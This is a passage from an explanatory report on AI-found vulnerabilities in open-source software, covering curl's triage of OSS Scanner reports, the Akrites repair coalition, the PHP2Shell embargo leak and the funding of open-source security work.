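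Maintainers also cannot ignore trivial flaws. curl assigns its own CVE identifiers, but the CVE catalogue has an appeals process, and Stenberg expects another body would register any genuine vulnerability that curl dismissed. To cope, the team refused all vulnerability reports during July. The break left the maintainers rested and, as far as Stenberg could tell in August, had done no harm. Since 26 October the team has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that outsiders can help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them.

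The maintainers who asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly wanted time to design patches. The slower pace makes their work manageable, but an attacker can find the same flaw just as easily while Anthropic holds the report.

### Companies that repair their own code

Organisations with paid security staff fixed flaws much faster. Firefox 150, released in April, contained fixes for 271 flaws that Mozilla had found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Including flaws found by other means, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

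After Anthropic sent Mozilla a first set of bugs in February, Mozilla built its own system on top of its existing fuzzing tools. The system directs a model to one part of the code, has it write a test that triggers the suspected bug, and runs the test. This filters out speculative reports before an engineer sees them. Mozilla connected the system to its usual process for removing duplicates, assigning bugs and releasing fixes, so that it could switch to Mythos Preview without rebuilding anything. The repairs still took a lot of work, with more than 100 people contributing code and others testing fixes and managing the releases.

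Mozilla rated the 180 bugs high-severity based on the type of crash. It does not check whether an attacker could exploit such a bug, which leaves more time for repairs. A single bug is usually not enough to take over a computer, because Firefox confines web pages to a restricted process, called a sandbox, and an attacker usually has to combine several bugs.

Cloudflare, which runs a large network that speeds up and protects websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare's team judged the rate of false alarms to be better than that of human testers. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) describes the work this took across more than 50 code repositories. About 50 AI agents search at once, each for one kind of attack in one area. A separate agent then tries to disprove each finding and may not add any of its own. For flaws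 in shared code, another agent traces whether an attacker's input could reach them from outside. Cloudflare considers this stage the most important, since a bug is not urgent if no attacker can reach it.

Cloudflare wrote that it fixed the flaws that needed action, but did not say how many there were. It also let the model write some patches, a few of which fixed the original bug but broke something else. Cloudflare therefore warns against focusing only on faster patching. A team whose tests take a day would have to skip them to promise a fix within two hours.

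Smaller companies can get part of this process through Claude Security. Each finding includes the model's confidence that the flaw is real, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*. In the product's first three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is over 20 times the number of open-source patches Anthropic knew of on 22 May, but the company did not say how serious the 2,100 vulnerabilities were.

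Anthropic attributes most of the difference to ownership. A company that scans its own code can decide on a fix and release it, whereas an outside finder must persuade a maintainer, often a volunteer, to do so. The Firefox case supports this explanation. Firefox is also open source, but unlike many open-source projects, it has a paid staff, who chose when to scan and how to sort the results.

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, has tried to give volunteers some of the same advantages. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that its central teams scanned 230 repositories with Mythos 5 over three days in August. Beforehand, 75 project committees each wrote a threat model, which sets out what the software must protect, which inputs it trusts, and what is outside its responsibility. Scans that used a threat model cost about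 a fifth less, because the model spent less effort rediscovering deliberate design choices. The foundation sent each project a list of findings ordered by practical urgency, with separately reviewed patches for the critical ones. It reported few false alarms but gave no figures for findings or repairs, which were still under way.

### OSS Scanner

Anthropic's review queue kept growing over the summer. By October its models had produced more than 29,000 candidates, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Reviewers had handled roughly 200 a week since May. At that pace, reviewing the other 23,000 would take more than two years, even if the models found nothing new.

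On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that removes human review at a project's request. It follows the example of OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, highlights the announcement's main condition, that reports arrive "without human review or triage". An enrolled project receives a first batch of reports by email, with steps to reproduce each flaw and sometimes a proposed patch. Later scans look for new flaws and for old ones the model missed.

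Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* limits the service to established projects that matter for infrastructure or users' security, and usually excludes new projects and close copies of existing ones. Anthropic intends it for maintainers who already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Maintainers can describe which inputs an attacker might control and how the scanner should rate severity, and can pause the reports or go back to receiving only reviewed ones.

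The deadlines are also looser. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that an unreviewed finding has no compulsory 90-day limit. If Anthropic later validates the finding, the period may start when it tells the maintainer. This makes sense because a publication deadline would pressure volunteers to fix something nobody had confirmed.

Before the launch, professional penetration testers checked 97 findings in 48 projects that an early version had rated high or critical. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure. Another 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used cryptography library, said even Anthropic's unedited reports were as good as or better than those written by people. Arapov especially valued working exploits,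 because engineers can run them to confirm a flaw immediately.

### What curl found in its 45 reports

curl joined OSS Scanner at the end of October, and on 5 November its maintainers received 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email. The model had rated one of them medium and 44 low. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg filed the vulnerability reports publicly over several days so as not to overwhelm the team.

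An early count came from the security company VulnCheck. On 9 November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) looked at the 34 reports that were public by then. curl had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, and nine were awaiting assessment. Nine days later, Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the verdict on all 45:

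- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- Thirty-six were ordinary bugs with no security risk worth registering.
- Three were not bugs.
- One was completely wrong. It had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

The confirmed total is one lower than in VulnCheck's count, so curl's maintainers may have reversed a decision on one report. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) correctly identified a bug but only 11% identified a vulnerability, so most of the reports that curl rejected still described something broken. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too often labeled a bug as a vulnerability.

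curl's rejections are weak evidence against Anthropic's true-positive rate, though VulnCheck took them as a reason to doubt it. Anthropic's firms concentrate on findings rated high or critical, and the curl batch contained none. curl is also one of the most heavily tested programs, and it had recently raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities. Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw* reported in May that an earlier scan of curl with Mythos Preview had also found little. curl confirmed one of the five claimed vulnerabilities, again of low severity. The rejections do show that the percentage of "real" findings depends heavily on who judges them, because a maintainer knows which sequences of commands no user would run.

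Even at two hours per report, which is quick by Stenberg's account, assessing the batch would have taken one person more than two working weeks and yielded five minor vulnerabilities. Some proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to read an overlong report and write the fix. On 18 November, 11 of the bugs were still open.

OSS Scanner also found a serious flaw in curl, CVE-2026-92392, which Luna Tong of Anthropic reported on 15 September, before curl joined. The flaw could let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file, though Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely because so many conditions had to coincide. The curl project confirmed the flaw within hours and rated its severity high, a level it had used for only two other vulnerabilities since 2021. It brought its next release forward by two weeks and shipped the fix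 on 14 October. Stenberg called the report and the accompanying demonstration awesome.

That case is good evidence of what the scanner can find, but weaker evidence about sending findings without review, because a named researcher submitted the report with a complete demonstration.

### Speed against the cost of checking

Skipping review saves the most time when a flaw is serious. In the test before the launch, human review would have spared maintainers only 12 of 97 reports, while a serious flaw could wait months in Anthropic's queue as attackers' models improve. Maintainers also have to repeat part of a security firm's review, because the firm may not know how people use the software.

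The balance is much less favourable for minor findings. Anthropic pays the outside firms, but OSS Scanner passes their work to maintainers, many of whom are unpaid. Curl's maintainers judged that 40 of their 45 reports were not vulnerabilities. The 36 ordinary bugs were worth knowing about, but Stenberg notes that users had never run into problems like these, and nobody needed to treat them as possible security risks. A less experienced maintainer might also have accepted the harmful patch.

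Projects agree to take on this burden and can withdraw, so shifting it to them is fairer than sending a flood of unrequested reports. Stenberg also expects that other people with capable models would have found and reported the same 45 issues separately. One organised batch is probably easier to handle than dozens of overlapping reports from strangers. But the service is meant for projects that are already coping. Those with too few maintainers still depend on the slow, reviewed route, and their users wait longest for fixes.

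Sorting by severity would keep most of the benefit. Anthropic could send serious findings immediately if they come with a working demonstration, and list the rest as ordinary bugs for maintainers to fix when they have time. Maintainers can already set how the scanner rates severity, so curl could try a stricter standard. Stenberg has said the project may reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial.

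## Shared repair of open-source software through Akrites

After working through one company's AI findings, a maintainer may receive reports of the same flaws from another company. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects, launched Akrites in June 2026 to merge such reports and help with repairs. Members work together on unfixed flaws, so Akrites depends on a large group keeping those flaws secret. In October 2026, two flaws in the programming language PHP showed how hard it is to maintain such secrecy, although Akrites appears to have had no part in the case.

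### Why finders duplicate each other's work

In May, Linux founder Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Poireault (2026) writes in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. The OpenSSL team told Poireault that the reports and enquiries sent to its security inbox had risen from around nine a month to roughly 70. According to the Akrites website, quoted by Linux Foundation employee Wheeler (2026), one flaw can arrive "described five different ways from five reporters in one week".

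Each of those five reporters may be following the usual disclosure practice of telling only the maintainer, so none of them can learn that four others have found the same flaw. The maintainer has to work out that the five reports share one cause, and may then have to choose between conflicting patches. Meanwhile, five organisations hold details of an unfixed flaw, and those details could leak.

Some organizations that find flaws also cannot fix them. Quincy Castro, head of security at Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, told Poireault that banks had asked for help with flaws they had found using frontier models.

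### What Akrites set out to do

In its launch statement of 25 June, the Linux Foundation (2026) named 19 founding organisations, counting Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub as one:

- AI and technology companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and GitHub, NVIDIA, IBM, Red Hat and Cisco
- Security and software-supply companies: Chainguard, Endor Labs, RapidFort, Sonatype and Zscaler
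- Banks: Citi and JPMorganChase
- Telecoms companies: Ericsson and Vodafone
- One open-source body, the Rust Foundation, which supports a programming language

Six of them had also been launch partners in Project Glasswing.

Members report flaws to a shared security incident response team, staffed by engineers the members lend. The team checks the reports, merges duplicates and prepares fixes. It then works with the upstream project, which maintains the original code that others copy. The maintainers keep control of their project, and details of the flaws become public through a single disclosure process.

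If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" and publish the fix itself. Some developers were worried by this plan. On a public security mailing list, Eli Schwartz passed on a claim that Akrites would take over any project that was too slow to fix a flaw. Wheeler, who does not work on Akrites, replied that the role applies only where nobody is active. His reply leaves open who decides that a maintainer is inactive, and a volunteer who answers email every two months could reasonably object to being replaced.

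The founders' open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* (2026), measures success by patch deployment. This is a demanding standard because Akrites cannot make organizations such as hospitals install the patches it publishes.

### Members, money and secrecy

Christopher Robinson is chief technology officer of both Akrites and the Open Source Security Foundation, a Linux Foundation body. According to Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*, each member must lend between one and ten engineers and pay a fee for one of three tiers (Associate, General or Premier). The 19 founders would therefore supply between 19 and 190 engineers. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund, provides seed money.

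*Patching the Commons*, an unsigned July 2026 comparison of four repair initiatives, lists three conditions for members who submit findings: Linux Foundation membership, an Akrites agreement and a non-disclosure agreement. Open-source projects can join only as Associates, at the governing board's discretion and without a role in governance. The comparison needs some caution because it describes Associate membership as free, while Poireault reported that every member pays.

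The same comparison lists the secrecy rule as TLP:RED until a single disclosure date. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels for how widely people may share sensitive information. Red, the strictest label, bars recipients from passing the information on, even to colleagues. Members' engineers who handle a flaw therefore learn of it before the public but may not warn their own employers until that date. A private contract binds them to this rule, and no regulator enforces it.

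### The record by December

In August, Robinson told Poireault that Robinson had received thousands of reports in two months, and estimated that 30% were duplicates. These appear to be the most recent figures from Akrites. The platform for handling the reports was still a draft at the time. It builds on VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon University's vulnerability coordinators developed in 2020, and adds language models to spot duplicates and write patches. Robinson planned a security audit and expected the platform to start accepting automated reports in September.

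Akrites does not appear to have published a count of repaired flaws or confirmed that the platform opened on time. Patch the Planet, a separate repair programme run by OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits, released figures sooner. *Patching the Commons* reports that the programme found 51 significant flaws and fixed 19 in its first week.

Removing duplicates will help, but most of the work would remain. If Akrites had received 3,000 reports, 2,100 would be left without the duplicates. At two hours each, checking them would take 4,200 hours, or five to six weeks for 19 full-time engineers, before anyone wrote a patch.

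Akrites also has competition. Poireault counts five repair initiatives announced within two months, including Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat and Athena from Chainguard. All three companies are Akrites founders. The US government has also started a vulnerability clearinghouse. The Linux Foundation's *FINOS announces intent to form OSERA*, which introduced another of the five, warned that separate efforts could fragment the work and lock users in to particular suppliers. Maintainers could receive duplicate reports from several clearinghouses. Akrites may avoid some of these problems, since *Patching the Commons* lists Glasswing and Lightwell among the sources of Akrites' findings.

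### Why each extra insider is a risk

Many users get open-source software through a distributor, which packages it. If the distributor hears about a flaw only on the day of disclosure, its users must wait for an updated package while attackers study the patch. Telling the distributor early shortens that wait, but its staff then also know about the flaw before it is public. OpenSearch's *Documenting our security issue response process* (2022), which set up an early-notice list for a search engine project, called such a list "a risk balancing act".

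The risk grows quickly with the size of the group. If each of *n* insiders independently has a probability *p* of leaking a flaw, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each insider has a 1% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 17% with 19 insiders and 85% with 190. The 1% is only an illustration, but Akrites does not have to show every flaw to every engineer, and the calculation is a good reason not to.

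The benefit of adding an insider depends on how many users it can protect, but the added risk is about the same for large and small distributors. It therefore makes sense to tell the largest distributors first and stop early.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An estimated 70% of websites run on PHP. The two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026).

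The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, traced one of the bugs back to a 2024 security audit. Nobody then knew how to use it to run code, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. The security team worked by consensus and had few people with the necessary expertise. Greig (2026) recounts in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that work on a fix stopped and restarted for months. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the foundation now wants companies that rely on PHP to fund its security.

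AI tools made the danger clear. On 11 August a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws, which the firm had found through Patch the Planet, according to Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*. OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them during audits. AI services from Anthropic and OpenAI had scanned PHP earlier in the year, according to Greig. The foundation made the repair its top priority and gave distributors the patch in advance. It planned to release the fix on 22 October, but the secret came out in stages:

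- On 17 October, Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws, as InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported.
- On 19 October, rumours appeared on social media. One source was a forum user who had not known about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.
- By the evening of 20 October, a video that Calif had published by mistake was circulating, and people were trying to build exploits from it. The foundation looked at several and found none that worked.
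- Early on 21 October, Chainguard released packaged software containing the fix. The foundation published its own patches later that day.

The foundation accused Chainguard of disregarding weeks of joint work and letting attackers study the fix while other users waited. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, replied that reports of exploitation justified the early release. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports do not hold up.

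Lorenc would have a good argument if attackers already had a working exploit, because secrecy would then have mainly held back defenders. Amazon's record is some evidence that they did, but an attempted attack may not work. Even if Lorenc was right about the attackers, Chainguard's release protected only its own users. It would have been fairer to tell the foundation and press for an immediate release to everyone, though the foundation said it was still packaging the fix.

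Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shut down supporting services until it could patch them safely, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026). Many other servers could not get an official patch because their PHP versions were too old. Greig cites a scan of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 showed unsupported versions. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive the fix.

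Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass exploitation attempts began soon after the release. On 30 October, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the world had largely averted a wave of website hacks.

In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The quiet outcome does not settle the question, because the flaws may have been hard to exploit on real websites, or the emergency patching and shutdowns may have worked.

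### What Akrites could have changed

Greig does not mention Akrites in a detailed account of the disclosure, and the connections are indirect. Chainguard and OpenAI are founders of Akrites, and Alpha-Omega also gave the PHP Foundation (2026) a grant for its security team.

A shared response team could have merged the findings of the separate audits. Its engineers might also have helped with the repair that stalled in 2024, although PHP's team would still have had to choose between unattractive fixes. Akrites would probably have done less to prevent the leaks. A non-disclosure agreement cannot bind a forum user who never signed it, and it does not prevent an accidental upload. It might have deterred Chainguard, whose release was deliberate. But only four months earlier, Chainguard had joined the other founders in calling confidentiality "non-negotiable".

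Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, compares this case to the flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in the internet's address system in 2008, which many suppliers secretly worked together to fix. Moussouris expects many more such joint disclosures as AI-assisted researchers audit the same widely used code.

### Do paying members get an unfair warning?

Under Akrites, an engineer on loan from JPMorganChase could learn of a flaw in software the bank runs, weeks before a smaller bank hears of it. The strict secrecy rule should stop the engineer from using that knowledge at the bank. But it would be hard to tell if the bank quietly switched off a vulnerable feature.

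Akrites nevertheless treats outsiders better than some of its rivals do. *Patching the Commons* reports that Akrites releases fixes to everyone at once, while Lightwell's subscribers and Athena's members receive protection before the public. Lorenc presents this head start as Athena's purpose, telling Arghire that the fix should be in place before a flaw becomes public.

The organisers of Akrites do not appear to have answered the objection directly. Their closest reply is Robinson's statement that the aim is to make fixes available "to the whole ecosystem". The open letter also gives a reason to keep the group small, since each additional member makes a leak more likely. That does not justify choosing the members from organisations that can pay. A public hospital network may need early notice more than a software vendor does.

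The founders have also promised to help operators of critical infrastructure install patches before attackers can target them. The launch documents do not specify whether these operators will learn of a flaw before everyone else. Telling them early would mean giving up equal treatment and adding thousands of potential sources of leaks. But if they learn at the same time as everyone else, they will have to install the patch before attackers, who can study it too, exploit the flaw.

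## Who pays for open-source security

Almost every company uses open-source software, but few pay to maintain it. Economists call this a public-goods problem because one user's copy takes nothing away from anyone else's, and nobody can charge for a fix that everyone may download. If a repair costs $100,000 and saves each of 10,000 companies $1,000, together they gain $10 million, a hundred times the cost. But no single company gains enough to pay for the repair alone, so each does better by waiting for someone else to do it.

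Very large users are an exception, because a cloud provider may lose so much from one flaw that it will pay for the fix even if its competitors benefit too. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, builds its services on open-source projects and gives this kind of reason for its grants. This helps explain why a few technology giants supply most of the private money. Software used by thousands of small organisations may never attract a donor if no giant depends on it.

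### After Heartbleed and Log4Shell

Companies have tended to pay for open-source security after a disaster. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the cryptography library OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of web servers. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Within weeks, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, and about a dozen companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, nearly $4 million in all. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and also funded other work. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation body with wider membership, took over the initiative's role in 2020.

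Log4Shell followed in December 2021. It was a flaw in Log4j, a library maintained by volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation and included in a vast number of Java programs. Two months later, Google and Microsoft founded Alpha-Omega, a fund within OpenSSF, with $5 million. In May 2022, the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF published a mobilisation plan that called for about $150 million over two years. Six companies pledged an initial $30 million.

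The organisers do not appear to have published a full account of how much of the promised money arrived. Alpha-Omega had awarded just over $20 million in more than 70 grants by the summer of 2026, according to Swillus's *Human Connections in a Sea of Automation*. That is about a seventh of the $150 million the plan sought, spread over more than four years instead of two. Companies also spent money on the plan's aims in other ways, so the total is higher, but probably well short of $150 million.

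### The money announced in 2026

AI companies became major donors in 2026, and much of what they gave was credit for using their own products.

| Month | Giver | Recipient | Amount and form | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic | Python Software Foundation | $1.5 million in cash over two years | Security of the Python language and its package index; the foundation's core work |
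| February | OpenAI | Teams that apply to its Cybersecurity Grant Program | $10 million in credits | Finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure |
| March | Anthropic, AWS, Google, Microsoft with GitHub, OpenAI | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | $12.5 million in cash | Helping maintainers handle AI-generated reports |
| March | GitHub | Projects in its Secure Open Source Fund | $5.5 million in cloud credits and cash | Security training and expertise |
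| April | Anthropic | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | $2.5 million in cash | Helping maintainers respond to AI |
| April | Anthropic | Apache Software Foundation | $1.5 million in cash | Infrastructure, security and community |
| April | Anthropic | Glasswing members | Up to $100 million in credits | Scanning their own and open-source code |
| August | Anthropic | Organisations that help maintainers | $35 million in credits | Patching, automation and new kinds of defence |

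The $1 billion that OpenAI promised in September is for defenders of essential services, so the table leaves it out.

Anthropic's $2.5 million gift in April was probably its share of the $12.5 million that the Linux Foundation (2026) had announced on 17 March. *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2026) counts five donors, treating Microsoft and GitHub as one, so an equal split would be $2.5 million each. AWS gave that figure as its share, and Anthropic's gift went to the same two bodies as the March money. On 7 April Anthropic described the gift as money already donated, and Zemlin of the Linux Foundation did not call it new. But only AWS appears to have published its share, so the equal split remains an inference.

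If this inference is right, the cash in the table adds up to $15.5 million, excluding GitHub's mixed fund. If the April gift was additional, the total is $18 million. Credits come to $145 million, so companies gave eight or nine dollars in credits for every dollar in cash. In August, Anthropic wrote that it had donated $4 million in cash through Glasswing. If the inference is right, more than half of that had already been promised in a joint grant announced three weeks before the programme began.

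### What $100 million in credits buys

At the April list price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, $100 million in credits buys 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. A real scan uses both. If it reads ten tokens for every one it writes, the credits cover about 2.7 trillion input tokens and 270 billion output tokens. The same credits would pay for at least 5,000 search campaigns like the one that found the OpenBSD flaw, which cost under $20,000.

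Anthropic's $100 million in usage credits cannot pay for maintainers' time. Anthropic listed $4 million in cash alongside the credits. If a security engineer costs $200,000 a year, that cash would employ 20 engineers for a year, while $100 million in cash would employ 500.

Whether $4 million is enough depends on how long maintainers need to check each report. Anthropic had sent them 5,087 reports by 2 November. At two hours each, checking them all would take about 10,000 hours, or five to six engineer-years, and cost $1.1 million. At two days each, which is also within the range that curl's Daniel Stenberg gives, the work would take 45 engineer-years and cost $9 million. The cash easily covers the lower estimate but less than half of the higher one. Neither estimate includes writing and testing patches, and the donations did not go directly to the projects that received the reports.

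Credits also cost the donor less than their face value, because list prices normally include a profit margin and unused credits cost the donor nothing. Glasswing's members, including Apple and JPMorganChase, can use the credits to scan their own products. Anthropic does not appear to have said how much of the $100 million in credits members have spent, or how much of that went on open-source code.

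Zemlin makes the best case for credits. Advanced security tools used to be affordable only for organisations with large budgets, and maintainers could not have paid list price for a model like Mythos Preview. If the model also writes good patches, it reduces the amount of paid labour needed. Zemlin reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel maintainer, was sceptical at first but came to consider some AI-written patches "pretty good". Somebody must still check them, as curl's experience with one harmful patch shows.

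GitHub's fund provides both cash and credits. According to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, each project in the spring session received $10,000 in cash, $100,000 in credits for Microsoft's Azure cloud, a subscription to an AI coding assistant and three weeks of security training. If GitHub divided the $5.5 million between cash and credits in that ratio, 50 projects would share $500,000 in cash and $5 million in credits.

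Anthropic designed its August fund, the Defender Advantage Fund, to focus more on repairs. It is for organisations that patch flaws in widely used projects, automate that work so that others can copy it, or rebuild software to resist whole classes of attack. TNW wrote that the money pointed at "the real bottleneck". That is true of the fund's purpose, but the $35 million is still in credits, which can help an organisation with paid engineers make more repairs but are no use to a volunteer with no spare time. Anthropic promised to announce the first recipients within weeks but does not appear to have named any by early December.

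### What grants have bought

Alpha-Omega has mostly paid for people. Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* gives its 2025 spending as over $7 million, including:

- more than $3.5 million for security engineers at major open-source foundations;
- $1.75 million to strengthen package registries, the online libraries from which programmers download components;
- $1.25 million for more than 60 security audits, or about $21,000 each.

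OpenSSF (2026) gives a lower total for the same year, $5.8 million to 14 projects. The difference roughly equals the cost of the audits, which may explain it. The 2024 totals are harder to reconcile, because OpenSSF reports nearly $6 million in grants and Alpha-Omega nearly $4.5 million in otherwise almost identical summaries.

AWS lists several results from 2025 that are easy to verify. The Rust Foundation introduced trusted publishing on its package registry, which lets developers release software without a long-lived password that a thief could reuse. Node.js developers fixed two high-severity flaws in the software, which runs JavaScript on servers. The FreeBSD operating system moved to a version of OpenSSL that will receive security updates until 2030. These improvements are useful, but much of this work prevents future problems, so nobody can count the attacks it stopped.

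OpenSSF reports that security engagements fixed 52 vulnerabilities in 2025. If these were the audits Alpha-Omega paid for, each fix cost about $24,000. Mythos Preview found several dozen OpenBSD bugs for less than the cost of one such fix. The comparison favors the model because its cost excludes repairs, but it shows how far the expense has shifted from finding flaws to fixing them.

In 2026 Alpha-Omega responded by placing 30 paid security engineers in projects and language communities, including Rust, Ruby, PHP and FreeBSD. If all 30 worked full-time at the assumed $200,000 a year, they would use up the $12.5 million in about two years. Some work part-time, so the money may last longer.

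One such grant went to Drupal, a system for building websites. It pays for part of the time of four people: one who writes fixes, two existing volunteers who review them, and one who looks after the website and its update system. Farriss explains in *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative* that the project did not hire one full-time engineer because Drupal does not let engineers approve their own fixes, and a single new engineer would have produced work faster than volunteers could review it. In six weeks the team resolved ten security issues, two more than it had promised for the full six months.

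The eight-issue target was low, and Farriss considers the count less important than what the team learned about handling reports. But the design pays for review, which addresses the problem that credits leave unsolved. By 30 October, Alpha-Omega was reporting 256 advisories over five months of the initiative. That count mainly measures how much work had arrived, since a project publishes more advisories when people find more flaws. GitHub's count of 191 new CVEs among the 138 projects it has supported has the same weakness.

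Alpha-Omega has much broader plans for the March money. It wants at least 10,000 critical projects to use advanced AI security tools before attackers can widely obtain them. Its founders also set a target of 10,000 projects in 2022, using the automated tools of that time. Split among 10,000 projects, $12.5 million is $1,250 each, enough for a day or two of an engineer's time. The plan therefore depends on tools that cost little per project and need little attention from maintainers. Alpha-Omega does not appear to have reported how many projects it has reached, and attackers may already have comparable models.

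### The Apache donation

On 7 April the Apache Software Foundation (2026) announced that Anthropic's $1.5 million would support its infrastructure, including build systems, security processes and services for its projects. The next day it announced that it would use the same money, and $250,000 from Alpha-Omega, to start a Responsible AI Initiative. The initiative has a fundraising goal of $10 million and will run for at least three years. It gives projects access to AI models, supports Apache software that AI developers use, and pays for events such as hackathons.

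FOSS Force's *Apache Spins Anthropic’s $1.5M Into ‘Responsible AI’ Initiative* (2026) objected that an infrastructure grant had "quietly" become seed money for AI. The complaint has some merit, because most readers of the first announcement would not have expected hackathons and a conference track. But both descriptions of the grant include security and release tools, and the initiative's best-documented work so far, the August scan of Apache's own code, is defensive.

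That scan also shows how much work a recipient must do to make credits useful. The Apache Software Foundation had been building its own audit system since early 2026. Alpha-Omega supplied a tool for drafting the projects' threat models, and Apache's security team checked each draft before use. Anthropic donated the model capacity, but Apache and its volunteers did most of the work.

Anthropic's gift, spread over three years, is worth $500,000 a year. The Apache Software Foundation has said it needs that much extra every year for its release tools alone.

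### Donors that sell the tools

Several of the donors sell the models that are flooding maintainers with reports. Stormy Peters of AWS acknowledged this in the March announcement, describing the models as "creating these challenges" and also able to solve them. The companies are therefore paying to relieve a burden they helped create, although they did not create the flaws, and accurate reports benefit everyone who uses the software. Google and Microsoft had funded Alpha-Omega for four years before the surge, but Anthropic and OpenAI joined them only in March 2026, when maintainers were already overloaded. Nothing ties the size of their gifts to the number of reports their models generate.

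Kroah-Hartman warned in the same announcement that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem, and looked to OpenSSF's staff to help maintainers sort the reports. Anthropic partly agrees. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to 15 countries* reports that the company sees the bottleneck as human capacity to check and patch flaws, and wants to shift its support toward expanding it. In June, Anthropic said it was discussing with outside groups how to expand review and patching.

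Credits can also win customers, because recipients can spend them only on the donor's products. This matters most for Glasswing's corporate members, which were to start paying once their free credits ran out. Volunteer projects are unlikely to become large customers, but a project that builds its security work around one model will need somebody to keep paying for that model. Apache has limited this risk with an audit system that can either run entirely on Claude models or use Mythos for the hardest analysis and models on Apache's own computers for the rest. The foundation has also invited other AI companies to contribute, and says its projects should not depend on any single supplier.

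Donors can stop giving when their commitments end. Drupal's grant covers six months and the Python gift two years, while the March announcement has no schedule for later payments. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, called for "sustained commitment" in that announcement, but OpenAI did not promise a yearly sum. Google and Microsoft are still giving to the fund they started in 2022, but a contract would be more useful than that record to a foundation deciding whether to hire someone permanently.

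Recipients have asked for more dependable funding. Farriss wants a lasting source of money that the community controls, covering release management as well as security. The organisations that run the main package registries similarly called on the companies that depend on these services to help sustain them, in a joint statement published by OpenSSF. Regular contributions from every large user would reduce free-riding more than another round of gifts from the same five donors, but the registries cannot compel anyone to pay.

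### Public money

Public goods are usually funded through taxes, because taxation prevents people from leaving the cost to others. Germany has gone furthest in funding open source this way. Its Sovereign Tech Agency, which began as the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, uses federal money to commission maintenance and security work. It invested more than €23 million in 60 projects in its first two years, slightly more than Alpha-Omega awarded in over four years. The agency can pay for dull maintenance that has no sponsor, and it does not sell the tools its recipients use.

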